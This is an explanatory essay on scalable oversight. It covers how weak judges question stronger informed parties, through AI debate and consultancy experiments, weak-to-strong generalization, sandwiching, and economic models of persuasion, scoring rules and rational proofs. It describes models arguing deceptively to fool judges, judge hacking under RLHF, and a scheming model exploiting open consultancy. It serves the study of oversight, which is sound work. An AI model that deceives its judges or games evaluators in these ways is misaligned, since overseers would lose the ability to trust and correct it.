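# How less-informed judges can draw knowledge from a better-informed party, and where they fail

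## A judge who knows less than the party being judged

A less-informed judge has to get reliable answers from a person or system that knows more than the judge does, and decide whether to accept them. People face this problem whenever they hire experts. Economists have studied it in the form of expert advice, and computer scientists in the form of a verifier with little computing power who questions a much stronger prover. AI researchers usually call it scalable oversight, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

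A homeowner finds a damp patch on her bedroom ceiling. A roofer inspects the roof and tells her that the lead flashing around the chimney has failed and that the repair will cost £2,000. She can't tell from the ground whether he is right. The roofer is the informed party, the one who knows more or can work out more. The homeowner is the judge, the one who asks, decides and pays.

The homeowner has four powers. She can ask questions, and a roofer who has invented the fault must then keep his answers consistent. She can have a rival inspect the roof, ideally one who gets the job if the first roofer turns out to be wrong. She can check a small part of the story, for instance by going into the loft to see whether the timber beside the chimney is wet. And she controls the payment, so she can hold back half until it has rained. None of these powers is as strong as it looks. The rival may be no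 more scrupulous than the first roofer, and a cracked tile would also make the timber wet. Holding back the money works only because rain eventually comes and shows whether the roof still leaks.

A language model is in the roofer's position when someone asks it for a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment and then has to rate the result. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* notes that a person who doesn't understand the science or its implications can't easily give feedback that improves the report. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a more extreme case, in which a model produces a million lines of very complicated code. No human could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. Any faults may become apparent only after somebody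 has run the code, when it is too late to prevent harm. The judge often has no rival to consult, either. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

### Two gaps

The roofer has two advantages over the homeowner. He has been on the roof and she hasn't, so there is an information gap between the informed party and the judge. He also knows how water travels under tiles, which creates a capability gap. If he showed her a photograph of the flashing, they would both be looking at the same thing, but he would still understand it better.

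Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, created both gaps, in information and in ability, in experiments where language models played every role. In some tasks the informed models received a question, two possible answers and an article, while the judge model received only the question and the answers. The informed models could quote from the article, and a tool checked that each quotation appeared there. In other tasks, such as school mathematics and logic puzzles, every model saw the same material, but the judge was a weaker model. They used GPQA, a set of very difficult questions, in both kinds of task, with and without an article that explains the answer.

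The distinction matters because a method that works on one gap may fail on the other. A verified quotation can close an information gap by giving the judge a missing fact, much as the photograph does. Nothing equivalent exists for a capability gap, since the judge already has the material but can't reason about it well enough. Kenton and colleagues tested debate, in which two informed parties argue for opposite answers before the judge. Debate beat the unaided judge when they hid the article from the judge, but gave mixed results when there was no article to hide. They also regard the hidden article as an artificial handicap, and expect the long-run difference between people and superhuman AI to include reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge.

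Real cases tend to mix gaps in information with gaps in capability. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5 on subjects in which they had no expertise, such as nuclear fusion and 3D bioprinting. The researchers hid no document from the judges, and they describe the setting as one of unequal capability. But the questions were simple in structure and hard only because the content was unfamiliar, so the model's advantage was arguably mostly knowledge. That is closer to an information gap, though giving the judges a single article could not have closed it.

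### Honesty and correctness

A statement is honest if the speaker believes it and correct if it is true. A roofer who sincerely believes that the flashing has failed is honest in saying so, even if the water is coming in through a cracked tile. A roofer who thinks the roof is sound but claims that the flashing has failed is lying, even if the claim later turns out to be true. *Truthful AI* (2021) makes the same distinction, using the terms honesty and truthfulness, and notes that hardly anyone can make many statements without ever being wrong, whereas a fully honest AI may be possible. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, measures honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the facts.

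It is hard to judge whether a model is honest because it is unclear what, if anything, the model believes. *Truthful AI* left open whether a system like GPT-3 had any beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* uses the consistency of a model's responses as a working substitute for belief. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), researchers can sometimes use a model's internal workings to find out what it assesses to be true, and can then tell dishonesty from incompetence. When they can't, honesty can't be defined in a way they can test.

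Honesty from the better-informed party helps the judge a good deal but is not enough. A homeowner whose roofer tells her exactly what he thinks will still be misled wherever he is sincerely mistaken. Experiments with judges mostly measure correctness rather than honesty, because the researchers have an answer key but no comparable key to the informed party's beliefs.

### How the verdict becomes the incentive

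The homeowner's payment rewards one roofer for one job, but AI developers also use verdicts to shape the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then adjust the first model to produce more answers that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces or supplements the human verdicts with those of another AI, which applies principles that people have written. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call the two AIs the generator and the evaluator, and note that the method has worked even when developers made both from the same starting model.

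In RLHF, an answer's truth affects training only through the rater's opinion of it. This is no great problem when the rater can tell good answers from bad ones, and Burns and colleagues describe RLHF as very effective in such cases. When the rater can't, training still rewards whatever the rater approves, including errors the rater regularly misses. A model that learns to win approval through such errors is engaged in judge hacking. According to Dung and Mai, RLHF assumes that raters recognise good performance and that the reward model faithfully represents what they prefer. A capability gap directly threatens the first assumption. Using an evaluator AI doesn't remove the threat, since it too may fail to recognise a good answer.

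A proposal on the discussion forum LessWrong describes a similar arrangement as a game for three people, who take turns judging while the other two act as seekers. The judge names something they want to learn. The seekers have eight minutes to find true and useful sentences about it and one minute to explain each sentence. The judge then gives each sentence one to ten points for how useful and interesting it is. The author had found a competitive mathematics camp unusually productive and hoped that rivalry would speed up learning.

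The author also guessed that the game would suit "shallow" knowledge, which is only a few steps of inference away from what most people know. Examples include the results of psychology studies and, for players who know basic machine learning, the theory of AI alignment. Mathematics and theoretical physics would suit it badly, because a player who knew linear algebra would end up lecturing one who didn't. A minute may be enough to close a gap in facts but not a gap in reasoning. One commenter objected that if the judge holds a subtle misconception that would take more than a minute to correct, the seekers score better by going along with it. The proposal included no results from actual play, so both the guess and the objection remain untested.

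### Measuring whether the help helped

Researchers usually test an oversight method on questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. They measure how often the judge picks the right answer with help, but the result is hard to interpret without a baseline.

The obvious baseline for a judge who gets help is the same judge without it. Kenton and colleagues set a floor by having the judge model answer without seeing the article, and a ceiling by showing it the whole article. Carro and colleagues asked each human judge for an answer before and after the help. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate, and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% in consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer without an opponent. The final scores of the two methods differ by about 9 points, while the changes differ by nearly 19. The larger figure calls for some caution, because with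 two answers to choose from, a group that starts at 41% would gain about 9 points by guessing at random the second time.

A judge with access to a capable model could simply accept its answers, which is a harder baseline to beat than the judge working alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after talking to a language model. The model's own direct answers were right 75% of the time, so the participants would have done better to copy them.

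To express results on a common scale, Burns and colleagues introduced a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR). They first train a small, weak model on correct answers and record its score. They then train a strong model on the weak model's answers, errors included. Finally they train the same kind of strong model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done. In the notation of *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025):

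$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on its answers scores 72%, and the ceiling is 90%. The strong model has closed 12 points of a 30-point gap, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.4. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the teacher's errors. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on the answers of a model at about the level of GPT-2, they typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% with an extra training term that encouraged confident predictions. Results were particularly poor on reward modelling, the part of RLHF that predicts human preferences and the task closest to the judge's own.

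Performance gap recovered (PGR) is reliable only when the ceiling is well above the floor. If the floor is 88% and the ceiling 90%, one percentage point of noise moves PGR by 0.5. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes that the measure is invalid if the weak model outscores the ceiling.

### Sandwiching

These measurements require an answer key, which a judge overseeing a model that outperforms every expert won't have. Sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021, lets researchers practice for that situation while experts are still available. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help. Once they are satisfied, the experts assess the results. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, people with no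 medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. If a method brings non-experts up to expert level, there is some hope that it would also help experts exceed their own level.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. Participants could only chat with the model, and an answer key stood in for the experts. One group answered exam questions from many fields (the MMLU dataset). Another answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words (the QuALITY dataset) and had five minutes per question, too little to read the whole story.

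| Accuracy (%) in the experiment of Bowman and colleagues | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts, earlier estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

PGR can be calculated here too, with the aided person's score as the middle value. The help closed 55% of the gap between the unaided person and the experts on exam questions, and 63% on timed reading. If the judge can simply defer to the model, the model's best score alone is a fairer baseline, and the figures drop to a still substantial 40% and 37%.

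The sample was small, however. Each task began with five participants, and the researchers dropped one from each because that person, unaided, had beaten the model. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which isn't possible when an overseer faces an open question. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when the conversation went beyond one turn. That pattern fits a simple strategy in which participants answer if they know and otherwise accept the model's answer. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone without anyone catching the model in an error, but its advantage shrinks as models come to know what their users know. The 2022 model was far weaker than current ones, so the 40% and 37% are poor guides to what the same chat would achieve today.

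Tasks with the right layers are also hard to find. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a common substitute, in which the non-expert judge hasn't read a short story and the expert has. This setup is easy to repeat, but because the non-expert lacks only the text, it mostly tests the information gap, not the capability gap. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) studies a case closer to everyday use, in which a person requests software in plain language ("vibe coding") but can neither fully specify what they want nor reliably check what they get. The expert only evaluates the finished software.

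## Questioning one informed party who is paid to convince

Often the judge has only one informed party to ask, and that party gains if she believes him. In the simplest version of this problem, which economists call cheap talk, he can say anything without penalty and she can check none of it. If he wants the same verdict whatever the truth is, she learns nothing from him. A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a firm that asks job applicants how good they would be as employees. They all say they would be good, so the firm learns nothing. But many advisers share some of the judge's aims, and then she can learn something even from claims she can't check.

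### How much unverified talk can convey

*Cheap talk and strategic communication*, a tutorial, uses the example of a financial adviser who always wants his client to invest somewhat more than is best for her. The best share of her savings to invest is θ, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The client wants to invest θ, and the adviser wants her to invest θ + b, where b is his bias. If she believed the exact figures he gave her, he would add b to each one. She would expect this and subtract b, he would add more, and soon she would learn nothing from his figures.

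Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the adviser can still credibly report a range that contains the truth. He could exaggerate a single figure slightly, but with ranges his smallest exaggeration is to report the next one up, which may be higher than even he wants.

The client responds to a range by investing its midpoint. At the border between two ranges the adviser must be indifferent between the two midpoints, which requires each range to be wider than the one below it by 4b. If there are N ranges and the lowest has width w, the widths add up to

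$$Nw + 2N(N-1)b = 1$$

Since w must be positive, N ranges are possible only if 2N(N−1)b < 1. With a bias of 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the adviser can use at most three. The ranges are 0–13%, 13–47% and 47–100%, and the client invests about 7%, 30% or 73%, respectively. An adviser who knows that the right share is 47% wants her to invest 52%. Both 30% and 73% are about 22 points from that, so he gains nothing by shading his report. The client's typical (root-mean-square) error falls from 29 points without advice to 13 points with it.

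Once the bias reaches 0.25, only one range is left and the adviser's message tells the client nothing. The formula gives only an upper limit on what talk can convey, because for any bias there is also an equilibrium in which the client ignores the adviser and the adviser, knowing this, says nothing useful.

### Choosing what evidence will exist

Now suppose the informed party can't lie about the evidence but can decide what evidence to collect. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to be right, initially puts the chance of guilt at 30%, and convicts if it reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, and must by law report the full results.

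Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 of them and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating report therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people and decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, counting the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits. She would also have been right in 70 cases if she had acquitted everyone without reading any reports.

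The judge reasons correctly and knows what the prosecutor is trying to do. Her beliefs after the reports must average out to the 30% chance of guilt she began with, but he can still raise her belief to 50% in 60 of 100 cases by lowering it to zero in the other 40. A higher threshold for conviction protects her. A judge who thought a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal would convict only if she were at least 90% sure of guilt. The prosecutor could then win only 33 convictions in 100 cases, about 3 of them wrongful, and she would be right nearly 97% of the time.

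The result depends on commitment. The prosecutor chooses the investigation before he knows how it will turn out, the judge sees his choice, and he can't distort or conceal the outcome. *Bayesian persuasion models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, applies the idea to mandatory accounting rules, which determine what a manager must report before he has seen the figures. The prosecutor needs commitment more than the judge does, because without it he would call every defendant guilty, and she would learn nothing and acquit them all.

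The prosecutor's commitment doesn't have to hold perfectly. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank's report is official only with some probability, and otherwise a political leader dictates it. If the prosecutor's reports worked this way, he could still get his 60 convictions as long as at least four in seven reports were genuine, because he could make the genuine investigations more accurate to offset the dictated reports. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) drops the commitment entirely. The informed party secretly runs as many experiments as it likes, then reveals whichever results it chooses, along with how those experiments were designed. Under a simple condition, it does as well as if it had been bound to report everything.

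### Evidence the party can hold back

As *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) began a separate line of work on parties who can withhold information but can't lie. This work produced the unravelling argument, in which the judge learns everything because she treats silence as bad news.

Suppose a surveyor has graded a house's roof from 1 to 10, each grade being equally likely. The seller can show the survey or withhold it, but he can't forge it. If buyers assumed that a silent seller's roof had the average grade of 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better would show his survey. The silent sellers would then have grades from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so those with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs too. That would lower the average to 2, so sellers with a 3 would show theirs, followed by those with a 2. Only sellers with a 1 would have nothing to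 gain by showing the survey.

The argument holds only if buyers know that the seller has a survey. Suppose instead that half of all sellers never had one. A silent seller may then simply have no survey, and buyers value a silent seller's roof at about 4.6. Sellers whose surveys rate the roof 5 or higher still show them, but those with ratings of 4 or lower stay silent, as sellers without surveys do. In general, a judge who doesn't know what the informed party knows can't tell whether a silent party is hiding something or has nothing to report.

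An expert may leave things out even when he wants the judge to decide well. In Davies (2022), *Why do experts give simple advice?*, an expert can recommend an action outright or add a condition under which to take it. The condition makes the advice more accurate if he is competent, but it also lets the advisee find out whether he is. In one numerical example, adding the condition would raise the chance of a correct decision from 50% to 60%, yet the expert leaves it out once he values his reputation about three times as much as a correct decision. The advisee can't penalize him for the omission, because she doesn't know which conditions he could have mentioned.

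### What the judge's questions add

A question can restore some of the pressure to disclose. A roofer reveals little by never mentioning photographs, but if the homeowner asks for a photograph of the flashing and he has no answer, she has reason to doubt him. Questions can also catch a liar in a contradiction. If the roofer says the water enters on the left of the chimney, he has to explain why the timber is wet on the right. Follow-up questions let her pursue whichever answer sounded weakest.

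Questioning can fail if a careful liar keeps his story straight or the homeowner doesn't know enough to ask for the photograph. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* lets a judge question a premise, propose a counterexample or ask for a test she can run, but it counts an answer as evidence only if a false claim had a known chance of failing the check. An answer that only clarifies the claim can guide later checks but is not itself evidence.

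*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested questioning with human judges who had not read a science fiction story and a consultant who had. The consultant argued for the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise, and could show the judge short, verified quotations. The judge could ask anything and decided when to stop. When skilled human consultants argued for the wrong answer, they deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the judges' mistakes, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The judge knew that the consultant had the story but not whether it contained a decisive passage. In some sessions, careful questioning did draw out the right passage.

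Judges caught weaker liars much more often. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that its clumsy lies were easy to spot, while judges remained somewhat suspicious even when it was honest. The result is encouraging for consistency checks, but it depends on the model being bad at lying, so the checks may not work as well on models that lie better.

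The judges also stated their confidence, and their score dropped with each extra round and dropped steeply if they were confident and wrong. Whether the consultants were humans or GPT-4, the average judge would have scored better by stating even odds at the start and asking no questions.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared judges who heard one party with judges who had no help. Human judges were right 78% of the time with a model as consultant and 60% without help, while model judges were right 54% and 48% of the time. But accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive. To make them more persuasive, the researchers had a consultant draft several arguments and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. This helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones.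 The judges' most common error, which Michael and colleagues had also seen, was failing to get key quotations from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer.

More questioning often made no measurable difference to judges' accuracy. Kenton and colleagues cut their sessions from three rounds to one and found no significant effect on the accuracy of their model judges, in consultancy or in debate. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether they could interrupt a debate with questions or only read the transcript. This surprised them, since judges who could ask questions could steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. But in a debate, an opponent already has a reason to raise points that weaken the other side's case, so the result doesn't show that questions are useless when nobody else will raise those points. In consultancy, questioning seems to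 fall short because judges who lack the text don't know what to ask for.

### Assigned and open consultancy

In these experiments, the researchers assigned consultants the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, whereas in ordinary use a model argues for its own answer. Michael and colleagues meant this even split as a worst case of RLHF, in which raters can't tell true answers from false ones. They acknowledge that a real model may well be right more than half the time.

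Assigning the consultant an answer to defend makes the judge's task harder because she gains nothing by simply trusting the consultant. If the assigned answer is right half the time, a judge who accepts 90% of arguments for right answers and 40% of arguments for wrong ones would be right 75% of the time, while a judge who believes everything would be right 50% of the time. If the consultant instead chose its own answer and chose correctly 88% of the time, as it did in the reading tasks of Kenton and colleagues, the first judge would be right about 86% of the time. The second would be right 88% of the time, even though she never catches an error.

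Assigned consultancy is therefore a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own comparison with debate. High accuracy in open consultancy can make judges seem more discerning than they are, because it may reflect only the consultant's knowledge. In Kenton and colleagues' open consultancies, the judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not. They were also worse at rejecting wrong answers the consultant had chosen than wrong answers it had been assigned, perhaps because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. Training a model on such verdicts would risk reinforcing its mistakes.

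Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that letting the model choose which answer to defend can work even if it is scheming against its overseers, provided that developers train it to be as convincing as possible. If the best argument for the right answer is more convincing than the best argument for the wrong one, a model trained to convince will pick the right answer. If the two are equally convincing, a scheming model can pick the wrong answer every time, whereas assigning it an answer at random would still lead to the right one half the time. Choice also helps on questions that take a long calculation. A model that can choose has a reason to do the calculation before taking a side, but a model with an assigned answer has less reason to, because the result may contradict that answer.

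The argument depends on whether the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood when nobody argues back. One commenter saw no reason to think so, and said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A non-expert who saw only one of them might accept either. Khan and colleagues found that consultants were more convincing when they had the right answer, but the gap in their win rates narrowed as the researchers selected harder for persuasiveness. The results from Kenton and colleagues don't settle the question, because they selected the sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly, rather than training their consultants to pick the more convincing side.

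### When a judge can trust a single model

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* examines what a person would need to safely accept one model's claim, even if the model is trying to deceive them. Its running example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, for instance that the keynote and Lee's panel don't overlap. She then picks requirements at random and asks the model for records showing that each is met. She rejects the schedule at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

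Her guarantee rests on four conditions:

- She knows an upper limit, q, on the chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, whatever the model says. With 100 requirements and at least one conflict, a random draw misses the conflict at most 99% of the time.
- She performs each check correctly with at least a known probability, c, even when the model words its answers to confuse her.
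- An honest model answers each request adequately with at least a known probability, a.
- She has time for enough checks to reach her standard of evidence.

Allowing for the organiser's own slips, a check passes a false claim with probability at most

$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1-q)$$

Her evidence starts at 1, and she divides it by this number after each pass. If she accepts only when the evidence reaches 1/δ, she will accept a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the model is dishonest and however it adapts. The third condition matters only for true claims, which she accepts with probability at least the product of a × c over all the rounds.

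If the schedule has 100 requirements, the organiser has a 90% chance of performing each check correctly, and she wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a faulty schedule, she needs 332 passes in a row. The example allows her only 20 rounds. Even if she made a mistake only once in a thousand checks, she would need 299 passes, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule would be about 74%.

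Repeating a random check lowers the chance that a judge accepts a false claim. Suppose the informed party claims to know the product of two matrices. The judge can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector and compare the results, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. In a worked example, five such checks keep the chance of accepting a wrong product below 3.3%. Multiplying the matrices in full would take the same total effort and be conclusive if done perfectly, but the judge in the example gets it wrong about 6% of the time. These error rates are assumptions, and nobody has yet tested whether people can perform the checks this reliably.

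The scheme also limits how far the model can steer the conversation. The organiser may follow up suspicious answers, as long as she keeps a fixed chance of drawing a random requirement in each round. Only the random draws give her guaranteed evidence, so in the calculation the model gains nothing by leading her towards harmless questions. But she needs a complete list to draw from, and a contested judgment or a piece of creative writing doesn't come with one.

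The researchers also ran simulations in which one model questioned another. The simulations left out the prescribed checks and the acceptance rule, so they don't test the theorems. On GPQA, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered and the smaller Haiku 4.5 questioned it, answers that Haiku accepted without revision were right 93.5% of the time, against 51.1% for the rest. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6% of runs, and in 9% when they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unrevised and only 25% of its right ones, perhaps because it challenged only the claims it partly understood.

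## Payment rules that make the true answer the best answer

The homeowner can't assess the roofer's claim that her ceiling will probably leak again this winter, but by spring she will know whether it did. She can therefore pay him in a way that makes honesty most profitable for him, though the obvious payment formula doesn't do this.

### Paying for a forecast

Say the roofer reports a probability r that the ceiling will leak, and she pays him £r if it does and £(1 − r) if it doesn't. If he believes the chance is 80%, he expects £0.68 from saying so and £0.80 from claiming that a leak is certain, so he exaggerates.

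The quadratic rule, or Brier rule, pays £1 minus the square of the forecast's error. He gets 1 − (1 − r)² if the ceiling leaks and 1 − r² if it stays dry. If his true belief is p, his expected payment is

$$p\,[1-(1-r)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-r^2] = 1 - p(1-p) - (r-p)^2$$

His report r affects only the last term, so misreporting his belief p lowers his average payment by (r − p)². If his belief is 0.8, he earns an average of 0.84 by reporting it honestly, 0.80 by reporting 1, and 0.75 by reporting 0.5.

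A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting one's true belief is the only way to get the highest expected payment. Good's rule, which is strictly proper, pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Under this rule, a roofer who calls a leak impossible and is wrong owes an unlimited sum. The quadratic rule suits a judge with a fixed budget better, because its payments stay within a known range. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) points out that the judge can also shift and rescale these payments so that none is negative, without changing the incentive.

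The quadratic rule also gives the roofer a reason to find out more. An honest forecaster who has no idea whether the roof will leak expects a payment of 0.75, and one who knows for sure expects 1. If climbing the ladder would settle the question for a roofer who has no idea, the climb is worth a quarter of the maximum payment to him.

But the rule draws out what he believes, which may be wrong. It also relies on him caring only about his average payment. If the maximum is £100, claiming to be certain when he is 80% sure costs him £4 on average, which won't deter him if the exaggeration is likely to win him a £2,000 repair job.

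### Paying for a proof without reading one

*Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) uses the quadratic rule where there is no future event to wait for. The judge faces a capability gap because the mathematical problem she wants answered would take her far too long to solve. She pays a prover who can solve it.

Take the logical formula "(A or B) and (B or C)", in which each letter can be true or false. There are eight ways to assign the values, and five of them make the formula true. Anyone can check a single assignment quickly, but with 100 letters there are more than 10³⁰ assignments, and no known method of counting the ones that work is fast in general. The prover and the judge proceed as follows:

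1. The prover sends one number, the count of assignments that satisfy the formula. The judge divides it by the total number of assignments to get a fraction r.
2. She flips a coin for each letter, which gives her one assignment at random.
3. She checks whether that assignment satisfies the formula.
4. She pays the prover by the quadratic rule, as if r had been a forecast that her assignment would pass.
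5. She accepts the count.

The random assignment passes with a probability equal to the true fraction, so the prover does best by reporting the true count. In the example, reporting five out of eight earns 0.766 on average and reporting six earns 0.750. Azar and Micali's own payments are twice as large. The judge has checked one assignment and has no proof that the count is right. She believes it because a prover who wants money and can do the calculation has no reason to report a different one. The slides of a talk also called *Rational Proofs* contrast correctness that a proof guarantees with correctness that comes from incentives.

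Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, one-message rational proofs, which rely on incentives, can settle questions that conventional one-message proofs can't. If the parties may exchange many messages, the two kinds of proof can settle the same questions.

The weakness of this rule is that it barely penalizes small errors, because it squares them. For a formula with 20 variables, a count that is off by one costs the prover less than a trillionth of the prize, so the prize would have to be about $11 billion for that mistake to cost him a cent. This matters when the judge's decision depends on a threshold. Suppose she wants to know whether more than half of the assignments work, and the true figure is 49.9%. A prover who reports 50.1% gives her the wrong answer. With a $1,000 prize, the lie costs him 0.4 cents, so a one-cent bribe would more than cover his loss.

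A prover also loses little by skipping the full count. If he instead estimates the fraction from 10,000 random assignments, he loses at most 2.5 cents of the $1,000 on average, and the full count may well cost him more than that.

Asking several questions in a row makes matters worse, because the prover may accept a small loss on the first to set up a larger gain on the second. Azar and Micali prevent this by shrinking the later payments until together they are worth less than the smallest possible loss from lying now. With 20 letters, the second payment is about a trillionth of the first. The amount a prover loses by giving a wrong answer is called the utility gap, and *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) looks for protocols, with one prover or several, in which this gap is substantial.

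Like the conference organiser's random checks, the method also needs a collection of cases to draw from, and a question such as whether a contract is fair doesn't provide one.

### Deposits and random checks

A judge who wants an answer and has no use for a probability can ask the informed party to bet on it. Knuteson (2016), in *Blunt Honesty, Incentives, and Knowledge Exchange*, describes a scientist who wants to buy a fact from a stranger through a broker. She hands over $100 for the answer and a further $100 as a deposit. The answerer stakes $50, and the broker keeps $50 whatever happens. They agree on a date by which she should show whether the answer was right, and there are three possible outcomes:

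- If she proves it right, the answerer gets his stake back and another $50.
- If she proves it wrong, he loses his stake, and $100 goes to charity.
- If she proves neither, he gets his stake back, and she loses her deposit to charity along with the $50 he might have won.

Because of the charity, the judge pays the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so she has no reason to call a good answer bad. If he believes he is right with probability q, and that she will be able to prove it either way, he expects to gain 50q − 50(1 − q) dollars, so he speaks only if q is above one half. The judge can move that threshold by changing the stakes. Someone who risks $450 to win $50 should stay silent unless he is at least 90% sure. She learns less from a bet than from a scoring rule, since a bet shows only which side of the threshold his belief lies on.

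The scheme works only if someone can recognise an error and prove it, so Knuteson restricts it to questions whose answers the buyer can eventually verify with evidence that convinces the broker. If the buyer can always confirm a right answer but can disprove only one wrong answer in ten, a bluffer nearly always gets his stake back, and guessing becomes profitable once he has a 9% chance of being right. A buyer who can't tell whether the answer is right may also invent evidence to recover her deposit. Knuteson relies on the broker, who wants future business, to reject it.

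Reputation can replace a cash stake. Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026), in *Anonymous Accountability*, model a panel of experts who each lean towards one verdict, perhaps because a sponsor employs them, and who want the public to think them competent. Once the truth comes out, the public revises its opinion of each expert. An auditor can publish everyone's leaning, nobody's, or only the number of experts who lean each way. On a large panel where almost nobody yet reports evidence against their own leaning, the reputational gain from doing so is four times as large when the auditor publishes nobody's leaning as when it publishes everyone's, and five times as large when it publishes only the numbers. Publishing everyone's leaning does worst because the public then excuses a bad report as the result of a known bias.

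If checking is possible but expensive, the judge can check a few claims at random and raise the penalty to make up for the ones she skips. Suppose a roofer makes £200 by inventing a fault, and an insurer inspects one roof in ten. If a roofer who is caught also loses the £200, lying stops being profitable once the fine exceeds £1,800. If inspectors miss half of the invented faults, the fine has to exceed £3,800. With a fine that large, an honest roofer may worry more about an inspector wrongly accusing him than about anything he does himself.

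*How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) describes a system in which a prover posts a solution and a small, randomly chosen group of challengers examines it. If nobody objects, the network accepts the solution and pays each challenger a nominal sum. If a challenger reports a mistake, she and the prover settle the dispute through a structured game, and the loser pays the winner a large penalty, which makes false alarms expensive too. The wider network steps in only if the dispute reaches the last round, and then it checks only the final response.

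A challenger still needs a reason to check. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) describes the verifier's dilemma: if penalties stop all provers from cheating, a checker can skip the work and report success. *It Takes Two* (2024) gives a short proof that honest proving and honest checking can't both be stable, because a check on an honest prover always returns "success", which the checker could have reported without checking. Suppose a check costs her $1 and catching a cheat earns her $20. Checking is worthwhile only if more than one solution in 20 is false, so she has a reason to keep checking only if some cheating continues. *It Takes Two* proposes paying checkers based on how their reports compare with one another, a method called peer prediction.

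### Scoring reports against each other

A judge who will never learn the answer but can ask more than one informed party can use peer prediction. In 2005 Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed treating each person's report as a forecast of what another person will report. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) summarise the method as scoring the belief about a peer's report that a person's own report implies.

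Suppose two roofers separately inspect the same 100 roofs, 10 of which are faulty, and each judges any given roof correctly 80% of the time. On average, both will see a fault on 10 roofs (some of them sound), only the first on 16, only the second on 16, and neither on 58. Each roofer therefore sees a fault on 26 roofs, and on 16 of those the other sees none. If the judge paid them for agreeing, a roofer who saw a fault would keep quiet about it.

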